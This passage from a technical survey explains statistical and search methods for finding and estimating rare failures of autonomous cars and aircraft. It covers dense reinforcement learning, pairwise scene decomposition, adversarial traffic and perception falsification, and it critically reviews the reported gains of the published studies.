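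The tester also has to see the full state, including anything inside the system that affects its later behaviour. The car in the earlier example crashes only after misclassifying an object in five frames in a row. The road looks the same after four errors as after none, but a crash is much more likely after four. The two situations need different values of v, so the state has to include the number of consecutive errors. A black-box tester may not know that the system keeps such a count.

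Even when nothing in the system is hidden, the simulator's state may be hard to read. Corso and colleagues note in their survey that detailed simulators are often large software projects, and that the result of a run may be easier to obtain than the true state at each step. One can use the list of past disturbances as the state. If every run starts in the same way and the simulator has no other source of chance, this list determines the true state. But different sequences of disturbances then never share a state, and the ten-step left turn again has 282 million sequences. In 2019, Koren and Kochenderfer instead used a recurrent neural network, which condenses the past disturbances into a short internal summary, so the search doesn't need the simulator's state.

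Finally, the simulator must be able to start from any state the tester chooses. Other methods that work backwards need this too, including one described in the survey that begins with a collision and searches for earlier states that could have led to it. That method was better at finding rare failures of an adaptive cruise control system, but it repeatedly had to restart the simulator from states that no run had reached.

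### Learning the policy instead of filling in a table

A neural network can represent the policy without a separate entry for each state. Adaptive stress testing also trains policies that choose each disturbance from the current state, but those policies are trained to find one likely failure. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) trained a network to approximate the whole failure distribution. For each state, the network outputs the centre and spread of a bell curve from which to draw the next disturbance. It learns one step at a time, so a longer run doesn't add parameters.

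Training the network requires samples from the failure distribution, which the tester doesn't have. The method therefore keeps a set of runs and gradually improves it. Each run has a weight, which is its likelihood ratio multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how close the run came to failing. In each round, the method draws new runs from the current policy and compares each with a kept run. If the kept run has weight w and the new one has weight w′, the new run replaces it with probability min(1, w′/w). The method then adjusts the network to make the kept runs more probable. The final estimate of the failure probability uses every run drawn, weighted by its likelihood ratio alone.

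The closeness factor lets near misses count while nearly all runs are still safe. With the setting Delecki and colleagues used, a run that falls 0.05 short of the failure threshold gets a factor of 0.0067, and one that falls 0.10 short gets 0.000045. When their likelihood ratios are equal, the nearer miss always replaces the farther one.

In one test, a controller has to balance a pendulum upright while random forces push it. The pendulum never fell in 200 Monte Carlo runs. The trained policy made it fall to both sides by pushing it further in whichever direction it was already leaning. A single bell curve per state was enough for both kinds of failure because leaning left and leaning right are different states. It would work less well if two very different disturbances in the same state each led to a failure, since a bell curve that covers both also covers everything in between.

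Delecki and colleagues report more accurate estimates than plain Monte Carlo and other importance sampling methods on four systems. They designed the method because dynamic programming had been limited to small sets of discrete states, and an earlier approach based on reinforcement learning had too much variance for long runs. But a run's likelihood ratio is still a product over all its steps, so the weights can degenerate in a very long run.

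### Leaving most steps alone

On an open road, hardly any steps affect the chance of a crash. If every disturbance in a state leads to the same chance of failure, then v(s′) equals v(s), and the ideal policy samples disturbances with their real probabilities, π(x | s) = p(x | s). The step then contributes a factor of 1 to the likelihood ratio.

Dense reinforcement learning uses this idea. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues call a state critical if the choice of disturbance changes the expected outcome. They remove all other states from the training data and connect the critical ones directly, so that a crash affects what the network learns about the last critical state before it, however long ago that was. They prove that this does not change the average correction to the network. Under the same simplifying assumption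 as in the "curse of rarity" argument, the variance of the corrections falls at least in proportion to the share of states kept.

In practice, nobody knows exactly which states are critical. Feng and colleagues used a simple traffic model to cautiously estimate the chance of a crash within a short time, such as the next second, and kept the states where the estimate was high enough. The method needs knowledge of how vehicles collide, so it is not purely black-box.

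Their first experiment was a search for crashes on a three-lane highway. A network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the tested car, each of which had 33 options every tenth of a second: 31 accelerations and a lane change to either side. Together, the eight vehicles had about 1.4 × 10¹² possible combinations per step. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. The dense version used the same algorithm but discarded 80.5% of the runs entirely and 99.3% of all steps, and it learned to cause crashes. In one crash, a vehicle cut in and forced the tested car to brake. After 28 uncritical steps, another vehicle changed lanes into the space this had opened, and the car crashed.

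Estimating the crash rate required a design in which the network controls less of the traffic. At each critical moment, the traffic model selects one vehicle and one dangerous manoeuvre, and the network sets only the probability that the vehicle carries it out. All the other vehicles behave as they do in real driving data from Michigan, so most of the likelihood ratio's factors are 1. The drawback is that a crash requiring two drivers to do something unusual at the same moment still depends partly on chance.

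The training reward is minus the product of two likelihood ratios if the run crashes, and zero otherwise. One ratio is for the policy being trained and the other is for the policy that generates the training runs. The average reward is the negative of the quantity that determines the estimate's variance, so a higher average reward means a more efficient test. But a run without a crash gets the best possible reward, so a policy that generated its own training runs could improve its score by avoiding the crashes that are hardest to evaluate. In the experiment, such a policy led to an underestimate of the crash rate. Feng and colleagues therefore generated the training runs with a separate, fixed policy, which chose the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

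For a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence took 190 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic and 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The 190 million agrees with the Monte Carlo formula, since this precision requires about 30 crashes and the crash rate is 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per test.

| Length of drive | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Reduction | Total distance in trained traffic |
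|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 times | 17,600 km |
| 2 km | 25 million | 17,000 | 1,500 times | 34,000 km |
| 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 times | 18,000 km |
| 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times | 45,000 km |

At 30 m/s, a 25-kilometre drive has more than 8,000 steps. The longest drive is about 60 times as long as the shortest, but the total distance needed is only 2.6 times as great. This is good evidence that growth doesn't have to be exponential in time, at least when dangerous moments are brief and a simple model can recognise them. The approach also held up in a more complicated setting, a simulated roundabout in Germany with heavy traffic, where the number of tests fell from 8.9 million to 3,760.

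These counts exclude the training, which ran on 500 processor cores. A developer could reuse the trained traffic for several versions of a system, since it gave a similar reduction for a second driving model without retraining. The check on accuracy is fairly loose. Feng and colleagues ran 234 million tests in ordinary traffic as a reference, but at the measured rate these would include only about 37 crashes, so a 20% error in the new method could easily have gone undetected.

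The largest reported gain comes from tests of a real car. Feng and colleagues drove a Lincoln sedan with open-source driving software around two test tracks in Michigan while a simulator supplied virtual traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with a calculated 25 million and 21 million in ordinary traffic. That is more than 100,000 times fewer tests, but they had replaced the detailed traffic model with a simpler one to avoid driving about 10,000 laps, which was too many for a university group, so the result isn't comparable with the simulations. The car also received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests didn't check its ability to detect other vehicles.

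The headline of University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* gives a factor of one thousand, but according to the text, the method can reduce test miles by 99.99%, which would be a factor of ten thousand. The highway simulations support a reduction of between 99.9% and 99.96%. Tsinghua University's *Accelerated crash tests for autonomous vehicles* repeats the full range of 1,000 to 100,000 and notes that it is not yet clear how far national testing authorities will accept such tests in place of real driving.

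### Fixing the disturbances in stages

For falsification, a tester can reduce the number of trials by splitting the run into stages. The tester searches for the best disturbance in the first stage, keeps it fixed, and moves on to the next. With seven options in each of ten stages, this takes 70 trials instead of 282 million.

The saving depends on the tester being able to judge an early choice before the run ends. Suppose the tester searches the left turn in two stages and, for the first stage, picks the option that leaves the vehicles closest together when that stage ends. The distances below are invented, but the behaviour is plausible for a car that waits when another vehicle is approaching fast.

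| Other driver's first stage | Distance after the first stage | Smallest distance possible by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up | 20 m | 6 m, because the car waits |
| Drives normally | 25 m | 3 m |
| Slows down | 30 m | 0 m, because the car sets off and the driver then speeds up |

The greedy search chooses to speed up, and no second stage can then produce a crash. An early choice rules out the failure when it leads to a state where v is zero and another choice would have kept v above zero. Robustness after one stage is only a proxy for v. It is a reasonable proxy when danger builds up steadily, as when a driver gradually closes in on the car ahead. It fails when the steps needed to cause a mistake make the run look safer at first.

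One remedy is to judge each early choice by the best complete run that follows from it. The survey by Corso and colleagues describes a 2018 method by Zhang and colleagues that does this with a tree search. Each branch limits the early disturbances to certain ranges, and an optimiser looks for the best full sequence within those limits. In the example, the method could discover that slowing down leads to a crash before the search commits to anything else. Every new branch needs its own optimisation, and Zhang and colleagues found that success depended on dividing the simulations well between optimising and extending the tree.

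Another remedy is to reject an early choice only when it provably can't lead to a failure. Las Vegas tree search calculates upper and lower bounds on the final robustness from the part of the run simulated so far. If the lower bound is above the failure threshold, it abandons that beginning and starts again. How much this helps depends on the rule. If a vehicle has to reach its goal within 100 seconds and gets there after 40, no later disturbance can make it break the rule, so the search can abandon that run. If the rule is never to collide, a safe beginning does little to rule out a failure, because the vehicle may still collide at the last moment.

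A tester can also simulate the stages out of order and join them afterwards. Zutshi and colleagues adapted one such method, multiple shooting, for black-box systems in 2014. Their version divides the possible states into cells, simulates short segments from random states within them, and looks for a chain of segments that leads from a starting cell to a failure. One segment may end several metres from where the next begins, even though both points are in the same cell, so the method replays the chain's disturbances as one continuous run from the real starting state. If that run doesn't fail, the method makes the cells smaller and tries again.

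## Can a crowded scene be searched one pair of vehicles at a time?

Dynamic programming works one step at a time, so the search no longer grows exponentially with the length of the run. It still grows with the number of vehicles, because dynamic programming needs the probability of failure, v(s), for every joint state. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer avoid that growth by splitting the scene into pairs, each made up of the tested car and one other vehicle.

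### Four small tables instead of one large one

With 900 states per vehicle, a single table for all five vehicles in a scene would need about 5.9 × 10¹⁴ entries, while a table for one pair needs 810,000. The four pairs together need 3.24 million entries, about 180 million times fewer than the single table. A sixth vehicle would add another 810,000 entries instead of multiplying the total by 900.

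A decomposition operator splits the scene's full state s into four smaller states, s⁽¹⁾ to s⁽⁴⁾, where s⁽ⁱ⁾ describes only the tested car and vehicle i. Dynamic programming then calculates vᵢ(s⁽ⁱ⁾), the probability of a crash if those two vehicles were alone on the road.

Removing the other vehicles from a scene changes how the remaining two behave. Suppose the tested car is waiting for vehicle A to cross the junction. Further back, vehicle B signals a turn but intends to go straight on. If B were the only other vehicle, the tested car would predict a turn, set off and crash, so the pair table gives a high probability of a crash. In the full scene, the car can't set off until A has passed, and by then B may have passed too. Pair tables can also get the other vehicle's speed wrong. If B is stuck behind a slow vehicle, its pair table is still based on an open road.

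### Putting the pairs back together

The simplest way to recombine the pairs is with a fixed formula, called a fusion function, such as the mean, maximum or minimum. Suppose the four pairs have crash probabilities of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and 0. If the two possible crashes have independent causes, the true probability of at least one crash is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.030. The mean (0.0075), maximum (0.02) and minimum (0) all underestimate it.

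These errors matter less for finding crashes than for estimating their probability. The policy from dynamic programming chooses each disturbance in proportion to p(x | s) · v(s′), so multiplying v by a constant doesn't change the policy. The mean therefore leads to the same disturbances as the sum, and the sum is almost exactly right here. The maximum can lead to different disturbances because it ignores changes in the smaller probabilities. If a disturbance raises the second vehicle's pair probability from 0.01 to 0.015, the maximum stays at 0.02, and the policy doesn't favour that disturbance. The minimum doesn't work for probabilities, because one distant vehicle reduces it to zero. It suits scores such as distance, where the smallest value marks the greatest danger.

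No such formula can account for A holding the tested car back. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer therefore use weights that depend on the full state:

ṽ(s) = w₀(s) · v_base(s) + w₁(s) · v₁(s⁽¹⁾) + … + w₄(s) · v₄(s⁽⁴⁾)

A small neural network, the attention network, calculates the weights, which are positive and add up to one. A second network, the base network, calculates v_base, an estimate learned from scratch for states where none of the pairs gives a good answer. With four input numbers per vehicle, the two networks have about 2,600 adjustable parameters in total.

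Because the weights add up to one, the pair terms together can't exceed the largest pair probability. If each of four vehicles has a 1% chance of causing a crash, the pair terms add up to at most 1%, but the true probability may be close to 4%. Only the base network can add the difference.

The networks learn from simulations of the full scene:

1. Simulate all five vehicles, using the current estimate ṽ to choose the disturbances.
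2. Give each state in the run a value G. If the run ended safely, G is 0. If it ended in a crash, G is the likelihood ratio of the part of the run after that state.
3. Adjust both networks to reduce the average squared difference between ṽ(s) and G.
4. Repeat with new runs.

The full runs correct the estimate because the average of G over many runs from the same state is the real probability of failure from that state. In the example with A and B, the pair table for B gives a high probability of a crash, but the full runs keep ending safely. Training therefore moves weight away from that table in states where A is in the way, and can leave it in place in states where A has gone.

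The squared difference gives a weak training signal when failures are rare. If the true probability is 0.001 and the network predicts 0.0001, the squared error is less than one millionth, so training hardly corrects the prediction. But the policy depends on ratios between probabilities, and this prediction makes the state look ten times safer than it is.

Another option is to keep a fixed formula F and add a learned correction, trained on the same kind of runs:

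ṽ(s) = F(v₁, …, v₄) + δ(s)

The correction δ can move the estimate above or below all the pair values. If the pair values are already accurate, training only has to keep δ near zero. However, the formula doesn't guarantee that the result is between 0 and 1, as a probability must be.

In *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) used the attention network but replaced the pair tables with solutions from earlier versions of the system under test, so that a tester need not start again after every update. In one set of tests, a car's blind spot shrank from 30° to 6° over ten versions. The base network guards against negative transfer, in which old solutions make learning worse. They report that reusing solutions can reduce the number of training steps, while continuing to train the old network often gave a worse final result than starting from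 scratch. When the systems failed in very different ways, the attention network could also do poorly unless it learned to transform each old solution's inputs and outputs.

### The five-vehicle test

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer tested the pairwise method on the left turn with four other vehicles. Normally, the tested car lets all four pass and then turns. In one failure, the last car on the left signals a turn but drives straight, and the tested car sets off too early.

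| Method | Failure rate | Average log-likelihood of the failures | Gain from decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0.0011 | −0.437 | 202 times |
| Uniform sampling | 0.033 | −7.374 | 6.7 times |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.0027 | −0.436 | 82 times |
| Decomposition | 0.222 | −0.947 | – |

The paper claims an increase of one to two orders of magnitude over importance sampling baselines in both of its experiments. This holds for the cross-entropy method, with gains of 19-fold for two vehicles and 82-fold for five, but the gains over uniform sampling were only 3.3-fold and 6.7-fold. The 202-fold gain over Monte Carlo is imprecise. The stated error margins fit about 10,000 runs per method, not the 1,000 that the paper mentions, so Monte Carlo probably found only about 11 crashes, and the real gain could be anywhere from about 110-fold to 400-fold.

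Uniform sampling looks better in this comparison than it is, because the crashes it finds are so implausible. If the log-likelihoods are again averages per step, over 19 steps, the length of the turn-signal crash, a typical failure found by decomposition is about 10⁵³ times as likely as one found by uniform sampling.

The method was still far from exact. The trained policy crashed in only 22% of runs. Over 19 steps, the failures it produced were about 10,000 times less likely than those from Monte Carlo. An exact policy's failures would be as likely as Monte Carlo's if all runs began from the same positions.

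It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the pairs, because Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer didn't test the networks without the pair tables, or the tables without the networks. They also don't report how many training iterations they ran or how many samples they used per iteration, though both are inputs to their algorithm.

Building the tables means trying seven disturbances in each of 3.24 million states, which takes 22.7 million simulated steps. With the same number of steps, Monte Carlo could simulate about 580,000 runs of seven seconds (39 steps) each and would find about 640 crashes. A tester who wanted only 100 crashes would therefore need less simulation with Monte Carlo, even before counting the training. As in the two-vehicle test, the tables save simulation only when crashes are much rarer than this.

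### One disturbed vehicle at a time

Splitting the state into pairs doesn't reduce the number of possible disturbances in the full scene. Four drivers with seven options each have 7⁴ = 2,401 combinations per step, and the policy needs an estimate of v for the state each one leads to. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer let only one driver do something unusual at each step, which leaves 4 × 7 = 28 options, or 25 different ones, since "no disturbance" is counted once for each driver.

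The other methods in the table probably had the same restriction. If uniform sampling had disturbed all four drivers independently, its average log-likelihood per step would be about −21. If it instead chose equally among the 25 options, with each disturbance's real probability divided among the four drivers, the average would be −7.23, close to the reported −7.374. If so, the comparison is fair, but each driver does something unusual only a quarter as often as in the two-vehicle test, which may help explain why crashes were rarer with more vehicles.

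A step lasts only 0.18 seconds, so two drivers can still misbehave in turn, but they can't both do so fully. If two drivers brake at 3 m/s² on alternate steps, each averages only 1.5 m/s². The search therefore excludes crashes that need two vehicles to brake hard together, or one to speed up at the moment another signals.

If four drivers behaved independently with the original probabilities, two or more of them would do something unusual in about one step in 300, and about 12% of 39-step runs would include such a step. The restricted policy never samples these runs, so it can't give an unbiased failure probability for independent drivers. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer acknowledge that the restriction simplifies the failures they can find, and leave estimating failure probabilities to future work.

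### Crashes that need two drivers

Suppose the tested car is following vehicle A on a two-lane road, and vehicle B is slightly ahead in the other lane. If only A brakes hard, the tested car changes lanes. If only B brakes hard, the tested car stays in its lane. If both brake hard in the same step, neither lane is clear and the tested car crashes. In each step, each driver has a 0.001 probability of braking hard, so the probability that both do is one in a million.

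When the tested car is paired with A, the other lane is empty, so the probability of a crash is zero. When it is paired with B, nothing blocks its own lane, so the probability is again zero. Any mean, maximum or weighted average of these zeros is also zero, so only the base network or an additive correction can make the estimate positive.

The network can learn about this crash only from a full simulation in which it occurs. Until then, the pair tables don't help, and a base network that hasn't learned to tell these states apart will sample disturbances at roughly their real probabilities. If the crash is possible at ten steps of each run, it will occur about once in 100,000 runs, no more often than in plain Monte Carlo. If only one driver can act per step, it will never occur.

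A single table covering the tested car, A and B would show the danger immediately, but tables for larger groups take a lot of computation. The figures below are for the five-vehicle scene, with seven disturbances per driver and no limit on how many drivers act at once.

| Other vehicles in each group | Number of groups | Total states | Simulated steps to fill the tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.2 × 10⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁷ |
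| 2 | 6 | 4.4 × 10⁹ | 2.1 × 10¹¹ |
| 3 | 4 | 2.6 × 10¹² | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| 4 | 1 | 5.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |

Adding a second vehicle to each group takes about 9,400 times as much simulation. A coarser grid, with eight positions and eight speeds instead of 15 of each, would reduce a group of three vehicles to only 17 million states. But even the grid with 15 values was probably too coarse to separate some safe states from dangerous ones.

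### What the pairs achieve on their own

The pairwise idea was first used to drive cars and later to test them. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (Bouton, Julian and colleagues, 2018) measured what the pairs contribute with and without a correction. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer cite its approach as similar to theirs.

In their main experiment, a car approaches a crosswalk that is partly hidden behind an obstacle, with up to ten pedestrians. The full scene has 22 state variables, while a scene with one pedestrian has four. Bouton and colleagues trained a network on the single-pedestrian scene to predict the reward from each of four possible accelerations, where a collision counts as −1 and a successful crossing as +1. With several pedestrians, they applied the network to each one and either added the predictions or took the lowest. The lowest prediction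 belongs to the most dangerous pedestrian, so taking the lowest corresponds to taking the maximum of the failure probabilities.

They then trained an additive correction on the full scene. Every method had a budget of one million training samples, which the corrected versions split equally between the single-pedestrian network and the correction. The table shows the fastest policy of each kind that had no collisions in 1,000 simulations.

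| Method | Average time to cross |
|---|---|
| Network trained only on the full scene | 10.70 s |
| Sum of the predictions | 10.06 s |
| Sum with correction | 9.84 s |
| Lowest prediction | 9.65 s |
| Lowest prediction with correction | 8.38 s |

Using the pairs alone worked better here than training on the full scene, and the correction improved the results further. A thousand runs without a collision are still consistent with a collision rate of up to 0.3%, so the experiment provides stronger evidence about speed than about safety.

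Decomposition helped less in a second experiment, in which a commissioner sets the catch for ten fishing boats that share one fish population. With four options per boat, there are about a million joint choices. Combining solutions for a single boat scored 12.62, hardly better than the 12.47 from always letting every boat catch 30% of the fish in its region. The correction raised the score to 13.9. The single-boat solutions don't account for how each boat reduces the fish left for the others, so the correction had more error to fix. Bouton and colleagues don't prove that the correction converges, and they warn that it could make performance worse during training because it starts from random values.

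*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (2019) extended the idea to scenes with several cars and pedestrians. For each action, the method uses the lowest probability of success and the lowest utility across all these road users, and the computation grows linearly with their number.

These results are encouraging for testing, but testing can't tolerate some of the errors that driving can. A car that responds to the most dangerous pedestrian will often be cautious enough for the others too, and an inaccurate estimate may only slow it down. In testing, if the estimate is zero for a crash that needs two drivers, it can't guide the search toward that crash.

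### Choosing which vehicles to disturb

Several studies since 2025 select a few vehicles to disturb instead of solving every pair. They mainly aim to create dangerous situations for testing or training, not to estimate how often failures happen.

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses one adversary at a time but rescores every candidate at each step. Another vehicle takes over only after scoring highest for several consecutive frames, so a brief spike doesn't interrupt an attack. Between 12% and 16% of runs needed a switch. In the validation data, the vehicle labelled as the adversary was among the three highest-scoring in 97.8% of cases. A good ranking can therefore rule out most of the traffic, but a method with one active adversary can't show how many crashes need two acting at once.

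Other methods choose a group of attackers. In *LLM-attacker*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a program that picks the attackers, then revise it based on how often the attacks succeed in simulation. They argue that earlier training methods relied on a single fixed attacker, although several attackers can be more dangerous and the best choice depends on the scene. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) starts with one adversary, then also optimises the paths of selected background vehicles. *KG-ASG* (2026) identifies a type of collision, then chooses primary and supporting vehicles for it.

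*World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct treatment of crashes that need two drivers. Its method chooses a primary attacker, then looks for the best partner given that choice, and allows at most two attackers. With 20 vehicles nearby, there are 190 possible pairs, but the method compares only 20 candidates and then 19.

During training, the method credits each attacker i with the difference it makes to the attack:

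Δᵢ = U(attack without i) − U(full attack)

U measures how well the tested car does. In the example with A and B, let U be −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. If either vehicle brakes alone, U stays at 0, so a method that tried each attacker separately would give neither any credit. If both brake, U is −1, and removing either one brings it back to 0, so each gets a credit of 1. Nie and colleagues also add a term for the whole team's effect. A separate network predicts whether a second attacker would make the attack stronger, and the method uses only one attacker if it would not.

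The method can only credit a pair it has already tried, though. It selects candidates from a simulation where every vehicle behaves normally, partly by how threatening each one looks. If neither A nor B looks threatening before they brake, the method may never try them as a pair.

Nie and colleagues tested seven planners in this traffic, including one they had trained against it. The average driving score fell from 70.24 to 67.46 out of 100. The progress score fell most, by an average of 4.6 points, followed by the time-to-collision score, which fell by 3.6. The collision score fell by only 0.4 points on average and improved for two of the planners. The attacks hindered the planners and led to more close calls, but this is weak evidence that choosing pairs of attackers finds many more crashes. Forcing the method to use two attackers in every scene could make the test harder, but it also made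 the traffic less realistic.

Keeping the group small also makes testing and debugging easier. For this reason, *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which tests several autonomous vehicles in the same scene, treats a low number of vehicles as a mark of a good scenario, provided that the interactions remain complex.

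## Can perception be tested separately from the rest of the system?

The pair tables describe each vehicle by a few numbers, such as its position and speed. A real car has to estimate these from camera images and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and errors in these estimates are disturbances too. A tester can look for such errors by searching over the raw sensor data. Or the tester can separate perception, which turns sensor data into a list of objects, from the software that plans the car's movements.

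### From positions to pixels

A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, each with 256 possible values. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) uses this example to show why nobody can search the space of possible images directly. The number of possible images is 256 to the power of 1.8 million, which has about 4.3 million digits. A run of 50 steps had 100 dimensions with two position errors per step, but it has 90 million with one such image per step.

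Nearly all of these images are noise that no camera would record. Testers usually simulate the sensors to get realistic ones. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, object that this takes a lot of computing and that simulated sensors are not yet realistic enough. They cite experiments in which perception software trained on synthetic images did not transfer well to real ones, or software trained on real images did not transfer well to synthetic ones.

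Splitting the system at the object list lets much of the search run without images, but it requires grey-box access. As in the truck study, the tester has to know where perceived positions enter the planner, and must also be able to replace the whole object list. The tester doesn't need to see the inner workings of either part.

### Perfect perception and useless perception

The method that Dreossi and colleagues propose, compositional falsification, first finds the situations in which perception makes a difference:

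1. Replace the learned component with an idealised one that is always right, and find out which situations are safe.
2. Do the same with a component that is always wrong.
3. Keep the situations that are safe with the first component and unsafe with the second. This is the region of interest, also known as the region of uncertainty.
4. Within that region, search for inputs that the real component gets wrong.
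5. Run the complete system on those inputs to see whether it violates the requirement. If it doesn't, update the region and continue.

The region of interest is U⁺ \ U⁻, where U⁺ is the set of situations that are safe with perfect perception and U⁻ is the set that are safe with useless perception.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle and can brake at 6 m/s². Its radar detects the vehicle from 30 metres away, and beyond that the car relies on a camera. Ignoring reaction time, the car needs v²/12 metres to stop from a speed of v.

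| Speed | Starting distance | Stopping distance | Camera always right | Camera always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 50 m | 19 m | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 20 m/s | 50 m | 33 m | Stops in time | Crashes |
| 25 m/s | 50 m | 52 m | Crashes | Crashes |

Only the second row needs a search for misleading images. In the first row the radar is enough, and in the third no camera could prevent the crash, so the method reports a failure without testing any images. The region of interest covers about 7% of the combinations of speeds up to 30 m/s and distances up to 60 metres.

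A component that is always wrong isn't necessarily the worst one. Suppose the planner steers around any obstacle that the camera detects and brakes for any that only the radar detects. The car may be safe in both cases and still crash if the camera detects the obstacle for a second and then loses it when the car is halfway through a swerve. Over 50 steps, a yes-or-no detector can produce 2⁵⁰ sequences of outputs, and the method uses two of them to draw the region. Relying on those two is safe only if an extra correct detection never makes the outcome worse, which holds in the braking example.

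### The braking case study

Dreossi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car with automatic emergency braking, which had to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle ahead. The car's radar had a range of 30 metres. Beyond that, the braking system relied on an image classifier to detect the vehicle. The search covered starting speeds up to 40 mph, starting distances up to 60 metres and all images of 1,000 by 600 pixels.

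To search the images, Dreossi and colleagues reduced each one to three numbers: the car's position from left to right, its distance, and the picture's brightness. A program turned any three such numbers into a picture of a car on a desert road. They generated 1,000 pictures, spread evenly over the three dimensions, and ran two widely used classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on them. They then interpolated between the results to get an approximation of each classifier that took little computation. The approximation disagreed with the real classifier on 9% of test pictures for AlexNet and 17% for Inception-v3. AlexNet did better when the car was in one of the two lanes than when it was in the middle of the road. They suspect that its training data had too few cars in the middle.

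They then took speeds and distances from the region of interest, paired them with pictures that AlexNet was likely to misclassify, and ran the full simulation. A negative robustness value means a collision.

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Robustness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 | Collision |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 | Collision |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 | Collision |
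| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 | No collision |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 | No collision |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 | No collision |

The last three rows show misclassifications that did no harm. At 25 mph the car crashed from 40 metres but not from 45. The tester therefore can't tell from the region alone which errors matter, and has to replay each candidate in the complete system. Replay also confirms that the classifier is the cause. When Dreossi and colleagues moved the vehicle in the second row from the middle of the road to one side, AlexNet recognised it and the robustness rose to 9.09.

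Inception-v3 gave an even clearer example of a harmless error. The search found one isolated picture, among many correct answers, in which the classifier missed the car. The car was 4.88 metres away, well within radar range, where the braking system doesn't use the classifier, so the error couldn't affect the outcome at any speed.

Other errors are harmless because the car has time to recover or the right reaction doesn't depend on the detail that was wrong. Piazzoni and colleagues describe a car that misclassifies an obstacle but stops for it anyway. According to *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), standard detector scores treat all errors equally, while a car that keeps replanning can compensate for some of them. A detector's score on a set of images is therefore a poor guide to how often the car will crash.

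The journal version of the paper adds an example in which a car has to brake for cows. The car's classifier was 95% accurate on validation images. The test skipped the first three steps of the method and searched the images directly, varying the cow's position, its rotation and the amount of red in the picture. Most of the misclassified images led to a collision in simulation.

Dreossi and colleagues don't report searching the same systems without splitting them, so their results show that the split search can find failures but not how much simulation it saves. Much of the reduction in the search space also comes from describing an image by three numbers instead of 1.8 million. Those three numbers don't describe rain, dirt on the lens or unusual vehicles, so the search can't find failures that depend on them. Someone also had to specify by hand which picture belongs to which distance.

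### An aircraft that steers by camera

A neural-network analyser can choose the pixels instead. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) studied a simulated Cessna that taxis at 5 m/s and takes one picture per second from a camera on its right wing. The software shrinks each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels, from which a small network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. A fixed formula turns both estimates into a rudder command. In 400 ordinary simulations, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds.

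Even the shrunken picture has 128 pixels, too many for a tree search to disturb one by one. Julian and colleagues used Marabou, a tool that can prove whether a network's output stays within given limits. They allowed each pixel to change by at most δ, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and checked with Marabou whether any such change could shift the rudder command by at least ε. They repeated the check for different values of ε, ten at a time, and found the picture with nearly the largest possible effect. The tree search then had to choose only δ and a direction, left or right, at each step. Failure meant getting more than 10 metres from the centreline.

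| Options per step | Largest change per pixel | Steps to failure | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.027 | No failure found | – |
| 2 | 0.028 | 26 | −125.8 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 21 | −147.9 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 11 | −98.1 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 35 | −215.9 |
| 6 | 0.035 | 46 | −249.5 |

At 0.040, pushing the aircraft left at every step was enough to steer it off the taxiway. At 0.035 it wasn't, and the search found a less obvious failure, turning the aircraft slightly right and then sharply left. The aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes, where the network was much easier to mislead. When Julian and colleagues repeated the disturbances from other starting points, the aircraft reached the edge only on the runs that crossed between dashes. Testing the network on individual pictures might have shown that it was sensitive in the gaps, but not that this was enough to steer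 the aircraft off the taxiway.

They also tried replacing Marabou with the best of 5,000 random changes at each step, which took about the same time. With a limit of 0.035, the aircraft never got more than 5 metres from the centreline. A rough calculation shows why the random changes did less harm. If the network's output were a plain sum of the 128 pixels, the most harmful change would be to move every pixel by δ in the same direction, which would shift the output by 128δ. The best of 5,000 uniformly random changes would shift it by only about 24δ, because most of the pixel changes would cancel out.

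The failures found are probably not the most likely ones. The searches with three or six options included the same two extreme options as before, so they could have found the failure with a log-likelihood of −147.9 again, but they found much less likely ones. The probability model is also crude because it depends only on the largest pixel change, so a precisely arranged pattern counts as just as likely as ordinary noise of the same size. Julian and colleagues suggest looking at skid marks and puddles next.

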